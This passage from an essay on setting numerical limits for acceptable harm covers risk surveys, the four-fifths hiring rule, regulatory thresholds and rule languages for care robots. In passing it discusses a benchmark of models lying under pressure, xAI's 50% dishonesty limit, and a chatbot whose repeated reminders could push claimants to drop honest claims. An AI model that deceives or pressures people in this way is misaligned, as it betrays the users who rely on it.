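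Preference data can't justify approving a device whose risks are unreasonable, and Ho and colleagues describe such data as supplementing evidence of safety and effectiveness, not replacing it. They find it more useful when the decision is close, or when patients accept more risk than officials expect. Where patients differ widely, the FDA could approve a device only for those who think the benefit is worth the risk. This works because each patient can refuse the device. A benefits claimant can't refuse the fraud model, so the agency has to choose one limit for claimants who disagree, and the average claimant's limit would be too loose for many of them.

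### How far apart the answers are

Surveys about self-driving cars show how much the acceptable level of harm depends on the kind of threshold. Liu, Wang and Vincent surveyed people in South Korea and China for *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*. Each person rated a series of risks, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people, as something they would never accept, find hard to accept, find easy to accept or fully accept. Half the participants rated risks from human drivers, and the other half rated risks from self-driving cars. The researchers then worked out what risk half of each group would accept.

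| Road deaths per million people per year | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Actual | 85 | 188 |
| Half accept, from human drivers | 10 | 2.1 |
| Half accept, from self-driving cars | 2.2 | 0.5 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that people want self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human drivers. That ratio comes from comparing the last two rows, and no participant gave it. Compared with current road risk, the cars would have to be about 38 times as safe in South Korea and 376 times as safe in China. *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019), which reports the survey behind the Chinese figures, treats the four-to-five-times ratio as "tolerable" and a risk about 100 times below the current one as "broadly acceptable".

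Ordinary driving is far too dangerous by the participants' own standards, yet people keep driving. Liu and colleagues think people tolerate the risk to get the benefits of cars. If so, the survey underestimates what people would tolerate, because it asked them to rate risks without giving a specific benefit to weigh against each one. But driving doesn't prove that people find the risk acceptable, since many have no other way to get to work.

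Shariff and colleagues asked Americans how safe a car would have to be before they would ride in it. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver. In a later experiment, participants on average wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers and a human driver to be safer than 68%. The researchers suspected that people set high standards because they overrate their own driving. Telling participants about this bias lowered their opinion of their own driving and the standard they set for human drivers, but had no detectable effect on the standard they set for self-driving cars.

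These answers are about whether people would ride in a car, not whether they would allow it on the road. A careful driver could sensibly refuse to ride in a car that is 10% safer than average and still be glad if a neighbor who drives drunk bought one. A regulator who used answers about riding to set a public safety threshold would be relying on the wrong question.

Answers about cancer screening vary even more. In *People's willingness to accept overdetection in cancer screening*, Ann Van den Bruel and colleagues (2015) asked 1,000 British adults how much overdetection, or finding cancers that would never have caused harm, they would accept. The median answer was between 113 and 313 cases per 1,000 people screened, depending on the cancer and the benefit of screening. Between 4% and 7% of respondents would accept none, and 7% to 14% would accept overdetection in all 1,000.

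*Exploring public preferences and demand for ovarian cancer screening* (2025) found that people would accept 205 false alarms for each life saved. The paper compares this with two studies of breast cancer screening. One estimated that people would accept about 48. The other asked women directly, and 63% considered 500 or more reasonable, while 37% would accept 10,000. The cancers, countries and methods differ, so it is hard to know how much of the gap reflects a real difference in what people want.

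People's willingness to accept harm probably comes partly from misunderstanding it. *Patient preferences for breast cancer screening*, a 2024 review, describes a survey of 803 people in the Netherlands and Australia. At least half said they would always choose screening, even if it found six harmless cancers for every death it prevented. Only 33% could then pick out the correct definition of overdiagnosis, the detection of such harmless cancers.

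### What distorts an answer

Words like "rare" don't reliably convey frequencies. In European medicine leaflets, a "rare" side effect is one that affects between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 people. Peter Knapp, Theo Raynor and Dianne Berry (2004) asked patients taking statins to estimate their chance of a side effect that occurs in 0.04% of users. Patients who read that it was "rare" guessed 18% on average, while those who read the number guessed about 2%. A claimant who says that wrongful flags should be "rare" could mean 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000. The organizer should ask how many out of 1,000 honest claims it would be acceptable to flag.

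Percentages can also mislead. "This model halves wrongful flags" is true whether they fall from 100 to 50 in 1,000 or from 2 to 1 in 10,000. Shariff and colleagues suspect that many people in their first survey misread "10% safer", which meant 10% fewer accidents, as a rank among drivers. In the second survey they used ranks for the answers, but the examples in the question still described changes in the risk of death. One example of "10% safer" was a fall from 1 in 600 to 1 in 660, which is a fall of about 9%. Giving the counts before and after avoids these problems.

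The number a person starts from can also affect the limit they choose. Vickers and colleagues imagine finding a doctor's cutoff by starting with risks of 2% and 98%, where the decision is obvious, and moving inward from both ends until the doctor hesitates. Someone who only counts up may stop early, at the first number that sounds large, so it helps to go in both directions and record where the person stops each time. If the two stopping points are far apart, the person's limit is a range.

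Describing the same outcome as a loss instead of a gain can reverse people's answers. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman (1981), people chose between two programs against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. Of those told that the less risky program would save 200 people, 72% chose it, compared with 22% of those told that 400 would die under it. An agency will probably get more agreement if it asks whether it is acceptable that 95% of honest claimants are unaffected than if it asks whether it is acceptable that 5% are affected.

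Another effect may not be a distortion. Shariff and colleagues describe research in which people preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working to one with a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself. The second vaccine goes wrong about half as often. But people may reasonably think that being harmed by something meant to protect them is worse than being left unprotected, in which case adding up the two risks ignores a difference that matters to them.

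### When the answer is "never"

Some people refuse to give any number. Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca (1997) called the values behind such refusals "protected values", which people won't trade for anything else, especially money. People who hold them often don't care about quantity, so destroying one species may seem as wrong to them as destroying several.

Philip Tetlock and colleagues (2000) found that people can be offended when someone even considers certain trades. In one experiment, participants read about a hospital administrator who had to choose between saving a boy's life and saving the hospital a million dollars. They thought worse of an administrator who took a long time to decide, even one who saved the boy. When the choice was between the lives of two children, they thought better of an administrator who took a long time.

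One can argue that "never" is a confused answer. Any agency that can stop payments will sometimes stop the wrong person's, even when caseworkers make the decisions, so a literal "never" would forbid the system people already have. Driving one harm toward zero can also increase another, and no finite amount of data can show that the true rate is zero. On this view, a person who says "never" means "very seldom" and hasn't yet thought about what they would have to give up.

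The other view is that many such answers prohibit an act rather than limit its rate. "Never let the software stop someone's rent money before a person has read the file" is a rule the agency can follow exactly, by not giving the software that power. Indifference to quantity then makes sense, because a single stop of this kind breaks the rule. People may also refuse to state an acceptable rate of harm because they expect someone to bargain with it. If claimants say they would accept one wrongful stop in a million, the agency can later ask them to accept two.

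The first view is often right for outcomes and the second seems right for acts, so an organizer should find out which the person has in mind. One way is to offer a choice with the same harm on both sides, as Tetlock did with the choice between two children. Suppose one system would wrongly stop three people's rent money a year and another would stop one person's. Someone who readily picks the second system wants as little of the harm as possible, and can probably discuss a low cap. Someone who rejects both systems is objecting to what they do, and no threshold can settle that objection.

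When nobody can rule out an outcome but nobody will say how often it would be acceptable, the agency can promise a response instead of a maximum rate. It would suspend automatic flagging after every wrongful stop until someone has found the cause, so claimants wouldn't have to name an acceptable number.

Surveys should at least count refusals on principle separately. Liu and colleagues offered "never accept" as an answer but counted it together with "hard to accept", so a refusal on principle looks the same as mild reluctance. Similarly, a tolerance of 0% in the credit study could be a prohibition or just a hope.

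### Asking in two different ways

The method can change the answer, so it makes sense to use two and compare the results. *Patient Preferences for Lung Cancer Treatments*, a study plan, uses a discrete-choice survey and swing weighting. In swing weighting, people imagine a treatment that is as bad as possible in every way, say which improvement they would want most, and score the other improvements against it. The researchers planned to ask about the same treatment features with both methods, so that a difference in the results would suggest the method had caused it. *Discrete choice experiment versus swing-weighting*, a comparison that used glucose monitors for people with diabetes, reports that there is little guidance on which method suits which situation.

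A smaller version for the benefits agency could fit into an hour or so per claimant:

1. Describe what happens now, in numbers of people out of 1,000 honest claims, and say what a false flag leads to. Avoid words such as "rare".
2. Ask a question with a right answer, to check that the person has understood.
3. Ask what the system must never do, before mentioning any limits. Sort the answers into acts and outcomes.
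4. Raise the number of false flags from zero until the person would rather keep the hand checks. Then start at 200 and come down. Half of the group should do this in the opposite order.
5. After a break, offer pairs of complete results, with waiting times, frauds caught and honest claims flagged. Repeat one pair with the wording turned around, so that "50 flagged" becomes "950 not flagged".
6. Work out the limit that each method implies, and check both against the models the agency could actually use.
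7. If the two limits disagree about one of those models, show the person its results and both answers, and ask which answer they stand by and why.

Suppose a claimant is asked directly how many of every 1,000 honest claims a model may flag, and stops at 25 when the number goes up and at 35 when it comes down. The same person's choices between pairs imply a limit of about 45. The present model flags 50, which exceeds all three figures, so there is no need to settle which is right. A new version that flags 40 is within the limit implied by the choices but above both answers to the direct question. If asked about the difference, the claimant might explain that the pairs showed payment in one week next to the flags, while the direct question made them think only of the fraud letters.

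In that case neither answer is a mistake. The 45 is the maximum risk the claimant would accept in return for faster payment, and the 25 to 35 is closer to an absolute cap. The claimant can choose between them knowing what each one means. If the claimant still can't choose, the organizer should record both limits, because averaging them would produce a limit the claimant never gave.

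## How regulators turn a legal standard into a number

An organizer can record two limits for one claimant and leave the choice for later. A regulator who wants a number usually needs one that applies to everybody. These are some cases in which official bodies have tried to turn words into something testable:

| Case | Words | Number | Who chose it | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US hiring guidelines, 1978 | "Adverse impact" | Each group's selection rate at least 80% of the highest | Four federal agencies | The employer's hiring records |
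| New York City, Local Law 144 | "Bias audit" | A published ratio, with no limit | City council and a city department | An outside auditor's calculation |
| IDx-DR, 2018 | Safe and effective | 85% sensitivity, 82.5% specificity | The company, in consultation with the FDA | One clinical trial |
| UN Regulation 157 | "Competent and careful human driver" | Starts braking after 1.15 seconds | Government experts at the UN | Simulations and track tests |
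| Britain, Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | "Careful and competent human drivers" | None in the Act | Left to ministers | Checks before and after approval |
| EU code for general-purpose AI, 2025 | "Acceptable" systemic risk | Whatever the developer writes | Each developer | The developer's own evaluations |

None of these numbers came from a survey of the risks people would accept.

### The four-fifths rule

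Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination. In 1971 the Supreme Court ruled that the ban covers practices that look neutral but exclude one group more than another without a good business reason. Lawyers call this disparate impact. The court did not set a number for how large the difference had to be.

In 1978, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other agencies adopted a numerical threshold in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (EEOC, 1978). If the selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, the agencies will generally treat this as evidence of adverse impact. A panel advising California's employment commission had already settled on 80% in the early 1970s. According to Dan Biddle, a consultant who has written a history of the rule, the figure was a compromise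 between members who wanted 70% and members who wanted 90%.

Suppose 40 women and 50 men apply for jobs, and the employer hires 12 of the women and 20 of the men. The selection rates are 30% and 40%, so the ratio is 0.75, below the 0.8 threshold. If the employer hires one more woman, the women's rate rises to 32.5% and the ratio to 0.81, above the threshold.

With so few applicants, the ratio mostly reflects chance. Even if women and men had the same chance of being hired, the ratio at an employer of this size would fall below 0.8, for one sex or the other, about four times in ten. A large employer, by contrast, can stay above 0.8 with a gap that chance would almost never produce. If it hires 34% of 4,000 women and 40% of 5,000 men, the ratio is 0.85, but hiring women at the men's rate would have given 240 more women jobs.

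The agencies accounted for this in the guidelines, under which a smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers. The EEOC's *Questions & Answers* on the guidelines includes a case much like the one above, in which an employer hired 16 of 80 white applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants. The ratio of the selection rates is 0.75, but the agencies would not assume adverse impact, because the Black selection rate would have been higher than the white rate if the employer had hired one more Black applicant and one fewer white applicant.

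The four-fifths rule helps officials decide which employers to look at, but it doesn't decide who wins in court. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022) explains that failing the rule is neither necessary nor sufficient for a court to find disparate impact, and that courts give more weight to tests of statistical significance. The two sides can also argue about the comparison group, which for firefighters in Brooklyn could be the population of Brooklyn or of the whole city. If a disparity is proven, the employer can still defend the practice by showing that it is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. The other side can then try to show that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact.

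### How the rule became a software setting

Programmers dropped most of this when they adopted the rule. Watkins and colleagues looked at seven tools for measuring model fairness, and six came with a suggested threshold of 80%. One of the six, Aequitas, also applied the threshold to other measures, so a model could "pass" an audit if one group's false-positive rate was between 80% and 125% of the other's. The seventh tool, Microsoft's Fairlearn, had no suggested threshold. Watkins and colleagues found a data scientist who had looked for one there and then taken 80% from a competing tool instead.

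They trace the change to a 2015 computer science paper that defined "disparate impact" as a ratio of 0.8 or less. That definition dropped the exceptions and the employer's defense. It also replaced "the group with the highest rate" with "the majority group", which gives a different answer whenever a minority does best. (The mathematics is easy to get wrong. Watkins and colleagues print the upper limit of the two-sided version as 1/(1 − 0.8), which is 5, when the tools use 1/0.8, which is 1.25.)

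The rule also assumes that selection is good for the person selected, so the result depends on which outcome an engineer codes as favorable, as it does with equal opportunity. The invented benefits agency's first-year flag rates were 13.25% for second-language claims and about 6.4% for others. The ratio is 0.93 if not being flagged is coded as favorable, which passes easily, but 0.49 if being flagged is, which fails badly. Neither result has legal meaning, because the guidelines are about jobs. The agency would do better to choose its own measure and tolerance than to borrow a number that a panel picked for hiring decisions half a century ago.

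### What US policy has done to it since 2025

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. According to the National Association of Realtors' *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability*, the order covers all contexts, not only employment.

In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issued *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, which concludes that the guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability based on effects alone and so push employers to consider race when they hire. The hiring example shows a similar pressure, since an employer at 0.75 can get above the line by choosing the next person because she is a woman, and choosing people by sex is itself illegal under Title VII. But the guidelines' exceptions weaken the objection here, because an employer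 with such small numbers faces little risk from a ratio of 0.75.

Former leaders of the EEOC and related agencies have disputed the opinion. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, they argue that the Supreme Court has for years treated the ban on intentional discrimination and the ban on disparate impact as compatible. They also object that the Justice Department relies on an opinion by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined.

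OPM, the federal government's personnel office, has since removed the guidelines from its own hiring regulations, effective July 31, 2026. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations* describes the practical effect on private employers as limited. The EEOC's plan to rescind its guidelines matters more to them. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) lists final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, but warns that such dates often slip. On that timetable, the four-fifths rule would stay in the EEOC's guidelines until January 2027.

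Title VII has not changed, so private plaintiffs and state agencies can still bring disparate-impact claims. The rescission would remove a number that was never the legal test, and the software tools can keep using it.

### New York City's published ratio

New York City requires employers to report the same ratio but sets no threshold for it. Under Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, employers may not use an automated tool to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results, including an "impact ratio" for each sex and each racial or ethnic group, which is the group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate.

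The law sets no minimum for the ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply with it. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers for employers, confirms that the law requires no particular action after a bad result, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

The department settled the details after two drafts and two public hearings. Its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) also covers tools that score people instead of selecting them. For these tools, the rule compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This comparison can miss a disparity in who the employer chooses. Suppose 50 men and 50 women apply, and 25 of each score above the median. The published ratio is 1.0, meaning equal rates, even if the employer interviews only the top ten scorers and all ten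 are men.

Publication can work without a threshold if applicants, journalists and lawyers read the results, but few employers have published any. Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audits. Employers decide for themselves whether their tool is covered, so nobody can tell whether the others were breaking the law or were not covered by it. Some may have decided that publishing a low ratio would invite a lawsuit. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

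### An eye test with limits fixed in advance

Medical regulators have more power because a company can't sell a device until it has produced the evidence. In April 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, the first autonomous AI system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina that can cause blindness. An autonomous system gives a result without a specialist looking at the images.

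US law asks for reasonable assurance that a device is safe and effective. For IDx-DR, the company's trial turned this into two minimums, fixed before it began. The system had to reach a sensitivity of 85%, meaning that it detects 85% of patients who have more than mild disease, and a specificity of 82.5%, meaning that it clears 82.5% of those who don't. In the form used for other limits, these are:

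g₁ = 0.85 − sensitivity ≤ 0

g₂ = 0.825 − specificity ≤ 0

The trial recruited 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. A reading center judged who had the disease, using better images than the system got and without seeing the system's answers. Of the 819 people with complete results, 198 had more than mild disease and the system detected 173 of them, or 87.4%. It correctly cleared 556 of the other 621, or 89.5%.

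Sensitivity and specificity both beat their minimums, but the evidence for sensitivity is weak. With only 198 patients, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 82% to 91%, so the true figure could well be below 85%. A Seldonian safety test of g₁ with δ = 0.05 would have returned "No Solution Found". The evidence for specificity is much stronger, because its interval lies entirely above 82.5%. A regulator who requires "at least 85%" therefore also needs to specify whether the estimate or the lower end of its interval has to exceed 85%.

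A company could also raise both figures by letting the system refuse difficult images. A third measure is therefore needed for the share of patients for whom the system can give a result, which was about 96% in this trial.

The FDA's regulation for this type of device requires companies to measure sensitivity and specificity in a clinical study but sets no minimum for either, so the 85% is not a general rule. The FDA can demand more of later systems or accept a different balance for a different disease. But the next company can't learn from the regulation alone what will be enough.

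### The careful driver

UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads while the driver does something else. Countries adopted it in 2020 for speeds up to 60 km/h and later raised the limit to 130. Such a system must not cause crashes that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable, judged by the standard of a "competent and careful human driver".

Guidance annexed to the regulation represents this person with a small model from Japan. When another car cuts in, timing starts once that car is 0.375 meters off the center of its lane. The model driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. Braking then increases over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, about as hard as an ordinary driver brakes in an emergency.

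Suppose an automated car is doing 60 km/h when a car doing 40 km/h starts to move into its lane. The gap shrinks by 5.6 meters each second. The model driver would use up 6.4 meters of that gap before touching the brake and about 3.6 more before the two speeds match, so 10 meters is just enough. If the gap was 12 meters, a careful human would have avoided the crash, so the automated car must too. If it was 8 meters, the crash counts as one that a careful human couldn't have prevented by braking.

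Engineers can run this comparison in thousands of simulated situations, and everybody gets the same answer. But this driver is careful in a very narrow sense, because it never steers around anything and doesn't ease off when a truck ahead looks likely to pull out. That kind of anticipation is a large part of what people mean by careful driving. A later amendment added a second model that starts to slow gently before a situation becomes dangerous. A manufacturer whose car reacts in half a second could also meet the standard while following other cars in a way no driving instructor would allow.

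Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 starts from nearly the same words. It requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles, which must aim to make authorized vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make roads in Great Britain safer than they would be without such vehicles. A vehicle could meet one aim and fail the other, because the first compares it with a human standard and the second with the present system.

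The Act defines neither part with a number. In June 2025 the Department for Transport asked for evidence on how to interpret "careful and competent", and it planned to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027. British courts have judged people against a "competent and careful driver" for decades without a number, but only one incident at a time, after something has gone wrong. Driving examiners do use a number, and pass a learner who makes up to 15 minor faults and no serious ones. That works for people because an examiner can assume that someone who parks and merges sensibly for 40 minutes also knows not to drive into a flooded road, but nobody can safely assume this about software.

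### When the developer sets the number

In the EU, developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that describes one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

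A company that signs the safety chapter must decide in advance which risks are acceptable. For each systemic risk, it must define measurable tiers that refer to what the model can do, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached. The code doesn't provide any tiers, so the company sets the number itself, runs the tests and explains the result to the Commission's AI Office, which under the AI Act's timetable has been able to enforce the underlying obligations since August 2026.

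Only some of the limits that companies wrote in 2025 included numbers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* placed a model in the "High" tier for biology if it could give novices "meaningful" help in creating known threats. The framework did not quantify "meaningful," so OpenAI's staff had to judge it. For AI that speeds up AI research, one way to reach the "Critical" tier was for a generation's worth of improvement to take a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

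xAI's *Risk Management Framework* came closest to measurable inequalities. It required the model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about subjects such as biological weapons. It also required a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test of whether a model under pressure will contradict what it otherwise states to be true. The second limit is:

g = dishonesty rate − 0.5 ≤ 0

Anyone with access to a model can check it against xAI's 50% limit on lying, but a model that lies 49% of the time passes. OpenAI's "meaningful help" standard is much harder to check, but it addresses the harm people fear. A regulator should probably prefer the vague standard with a good explanation to the precise one without an explanation, but it would be better to ask xAI why it chose 50%.

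Requiring a tier that the model hasn't reached makes companies think ahead, but it also means that each company has to keep adding higher tiers as models improve. The code can't prevent what counts as "acceptable" from drifting upward with the tiers unless the AI Office is willing to reject a company's reasons.

### Fixed numbers and open standards

The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in *Rules versus Standards* (1992) that a precise rule takes more work to write than a standard but less to apply, so it is worth writing for situations that come up often. Hiring is one such situation. An employer can calculate a selection ratio in a minute, before anyone complains, and a small agency can screen thousands of employers. A claimants' group without a lawyer also benefits from a number, because under an open standard such as "reasonable" it may have to wait years for a court to define the word.

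A precise limit also lets people work out the least they have to do to comply. From 2009, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognized the official emissions test and ran the full pollution controls only during the test. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. An open-ended legal standard is harder to cheat this way because nobody knows in advance exactly what the test will be, although a company with good lawyers can exploit vagueness too.

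Numerical limits can also become outdated. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. This threshold applies to how a model is built, not to what it does, and it becomes a worse guide as developers learn to get more from the same computing. The Commission can change the figure without a new act of parliament. Regulation 157 had to be amended before it could cover ordinary motorway speeds. A standard like "careful and competent" needs no amendment because courts can expect more of cars as cars improve.

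A regulator can use both a number and human judgment. Under the four-fifths rule, as the agencies wrote it, a number determined who got a closer look, and people who could consider sample sizes and reasons made the final judgment. The invented benefits agency could do the same by agreeing that if the model flags more than 5% of honest claims in any district in a quarter, an outside reviewer must examine the cases and publish an explanation. Residents could see when the agency had exceeded the threshold, and the agency would gain little from getting one claim below it if the reviewer could also investigate at 4.9%.

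## Stating limits on open-ended behavior with rules, exceptions and checklists

A fraud model makes the same kind of decision about every claim, so a single rate can show how often it treats honest people badly. A robot that looks after someone at home does many different things, and whether each one is acceptable depends on the circumstances. It should call an ambulance if the person has collapsed, but not if they are on the floor looking for a slipper. A limit such as "call an ambulance on at most 5% of days" would still allow both needless and missed calls. People need a way to state when the robot must call, how quickly it must do so, and when it must not call.

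With chatbots, harm can also build up over a conversation. Suppose the invented benefits agency's chatbot sometimes suggests that claimants check whether they are entitled to the money. One reminder is harmless, but six in one conversation might persuade someone to withdraw an honest claim. A reviewer who judged each message separately would pass all six. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, argue that most safeguards have this weakness. Their systems, for small talk, autism therapy at home and calming conflicts in schools, monitor the whole interaction. The agency could do the same with a rule that the chatbot must not repeat the reminder unless the claimant asks.

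### From principles to rules

*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) sets out a method for writing limits that depend on circumstances. Its example is a prototype robot that helps someone with mild cognitive and physical impairments to cook pasta, and calls for help after a fall or a fire. The robot's developers chose these tasks with potential users and their carers at an Alzheimer's center in Barcelona.

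The method starts with a list of the robot's capabilities. Some are events, which happen at a particular moment, such as a smoke alarm or a call to emergency support. Others are measures, which the robot can look up when it needs them, such as whether the person is busy. Rules can only use what is on the list, so nobody can write an exception for a sleeping person if the robot can't tell when someone is asleep.

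A group, which should include ethicists, lawyers, developers and users, then names the principles that matter, such as avoiding harm and respecting autonomy. The robot can't observe autonomy, so the group chooses an observable proxy, in this case whether the person agrees to a call. The proxy is imperfect because someone confused after a fall may refuse help they would normally want.

Finally, the group writes rules in the form "when ... then ... within ... unless ...". In plain English, the robot's three sample rules are:

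- When it is mealtime, then tell the person within 10 minutes, unless they are busy, in which case remind them later.
- When the smoke alarm sounds, then call emergency support within 2 minutes.
- When the person is on the floor, then call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless they do not assent, in which case do not call for 4 minutes.

Each of these times is a threshold, and Calinescu and colleagues don't explain how they were chosen. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar smoke-alarm rule with a limit of 300 seconds (5 minutes). The question to ask residents is how long a robot may wait before it reports a fire.

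### How two sensible rules can clash

Suppose the person falls at 10:00 and refuses help. The robot must not call before 10:04. If the smoke alarm sounds at 10:01, the robot must call by 10:03, so it can't obey both rules. If the alarm sounds at 10:03, the robot has until 10:05 and can obey both by calling just after 10:04. After a fall, the rules therefore clash only if the alarm sounds within the next two minutes.

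Calinescu and colleagues describe the conflict differently. The ban on calling lasts 4 minutes in their table of rules but 3 minutes in their text, where they also write that the rules clash if the alarm sounds within 3 minutes of the fall. That is wrong for both versions, since a 3-minute ban would clash only with an alarm in the first minute. Experts in the language made this mistake, so a care-home manager could too, which is a good reason to have a program check the timing.

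Their repair shortens the ban to 1 minute, so the robot always has time to report a fire that starts after a fall. The rules can still clash if the alarm comes first. If it sounds at 10:00, and the robot hasn't called when the person falls at 10:01:30 and refuses help, the ban lasts until 10:02:30, but the deadline for reporting the fire is 10:02. With the shorter ban, the robot also has to respect a refusal for only a minute.

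It would be simpler to add an exception to the fall rule, so that a refusal doesn't block a call while the smoke alarm is sounding. Most people would presumably want that. Calinescu and colleagues give the alarm priority when they describe how the finished robot would work, but not in the written rules.

The fall rule has a worse problem, because the robot would treat an unconscious person, who can't assent, as if they had refused help. In the revised rule, the ban applies only if the person is responsive and does not assent. The robot therefore needs a new way to tell whether someone is responsive, such as asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a reply.

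### What checking the rules has found

In the largest test of this language, Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, had eight people write 233 rules for nine systems, including a robot that dresses people and a drone that detects diseased trees. The eight were an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers. They reviewed the rules by hand before running a program that checks for four kinds of problem:

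| Problem | Meaning | Example | Number found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | In some situation, the system can't obey every rule | The fall and smoke-alarm rules | 20 |
| Redundancy | Other rules already require the same thing | A rule to open the curtains within 30 minutes, when two others together require it within 20 | 8 |
| Insufficiency | The system can obey every rule and still do something unacceptable | A robot suggests stopping medication, and no rule forbids it | 38 |
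| Over-restriction | The rules stop the system from doing its job | The robot can't call for an unconscious person | 2 |

(These counts add up to 68, although the abstract gives 62.) None of the conflicts occurred every time a rule applied, probably because the group had already removed those by hand. The 20 remaining conflicts arose only in unusual combinations of circumstances, which people find hard to spot. More than half of the problems were omissions, but the program can find an omission only if someone has listed the bad outcome as a concern.

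The program also treats the names in the rules as meaningless labels. If one rule mutes notifications when the battery is low and another sends the user a warning, the program detects no conflict unless someone specifies that a muted device can't deliver a warning. In *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models*, Feng, Marsso and colleagues (2024) had a language model suggest such connections for the same nine systems. Non-engineers judged only 53 of its 103 suggestions correct, but adding those 53 revealed 13 more problems.

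The same study compared ways of writing rules for a robot that helps people with dementia. A lawyer and a doctor who followed the method without the checking program wrote 57 rules, which contained 36 conflicts and redundancies. A philosopher and a psychologist who used the program wrote 26 rules and finished with none. Checking and repairing took at least twice as long. Different people wrote the two sets, so it's unclear how much of the difference came from the program.

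The developers describe the language as accessible to people without a technical background, but the evidence for this is weak. In both 2024 studies, the rule writers were professionals and co-authors. Kolyakov and colleagues report that eight users found writing rules difficult and slow, partly because the software didn't point out typing errors or undefined events. A newer version does. None of these studies tested whether the people a robot would look after could write the rules.

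Exceptions can have further exceptions, and then their order matters. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) gives nine rules for a robot that helps patients with diabetes to exercise and keep to a diet. When a patient stops exercising, the robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise. If the patient did too few repetitions, the robot encourages them instead. If it has already encouraged them, it asks how they are. If the exercise has caused a physical problem, it then suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

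The last exception that applies takes priority, but the designers intend the robot to check for physical problems only after it has encouraged the patient. So if a patient stops because of pain, the robot will first urge them to continue. The designers leave severe problems to the robot's other software. A physiotherapist could object to this order without knowing any logic, if someone explained it to them.

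### Restricted language for requirements

Engineers already use similar sentence patterns. Alistair Mavin and colleagues at Rolls-Royce published EARS, the Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax, in 2009. It uses "when" for events, "while" for continuing states, "where" for optional features and "if ... then" for things that go wrong. For example, "When the smoke alarm sounds, the robot shall call emergency support within 2 minutes" follows the pattern for events. EARS makes requirements clearer to people, but it doesn't turn them into formulas.

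In NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET), people write each requirement as a sentence with fixed slots for the condition, the part of the system, the timing and the response. According to *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026), FRET translates these sentences into formulas, and other programs can then check whether any system could satisfy them all. But people have to learn the template and notice when their meaning doesn't fit it.

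### Hard and soft constraints in ordinary language

A language model could let people state limits without learning a template. *U-Define* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a planning assistant that lets people write constraints in their own words and mark each one as hard (the plan must never break it) or soft (a preference). An earlier version had a slider for how strictly to enforce each constraint, but people didn't know which number to choose. Most people find it easier to distinguish a requirement from a preference than to distinguish 60% strictness from 70%.

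The assistant works as follows:

1. A language model translates each hard constraint into linear temporal logic, a notation for the order of events that has symbols for "always", "eventually" and "until".
2. The system translates the result back into ordinary language, and the user accepts it or deletes it and tries again.
3. Another language model writes three candidate plans.
4. A model checker, a program that searches all the possible states of a system for violations, lists the hard constraints that each plan breaks.
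5. A language model gives each plan one to five stars for how well it follows the soft constraints.

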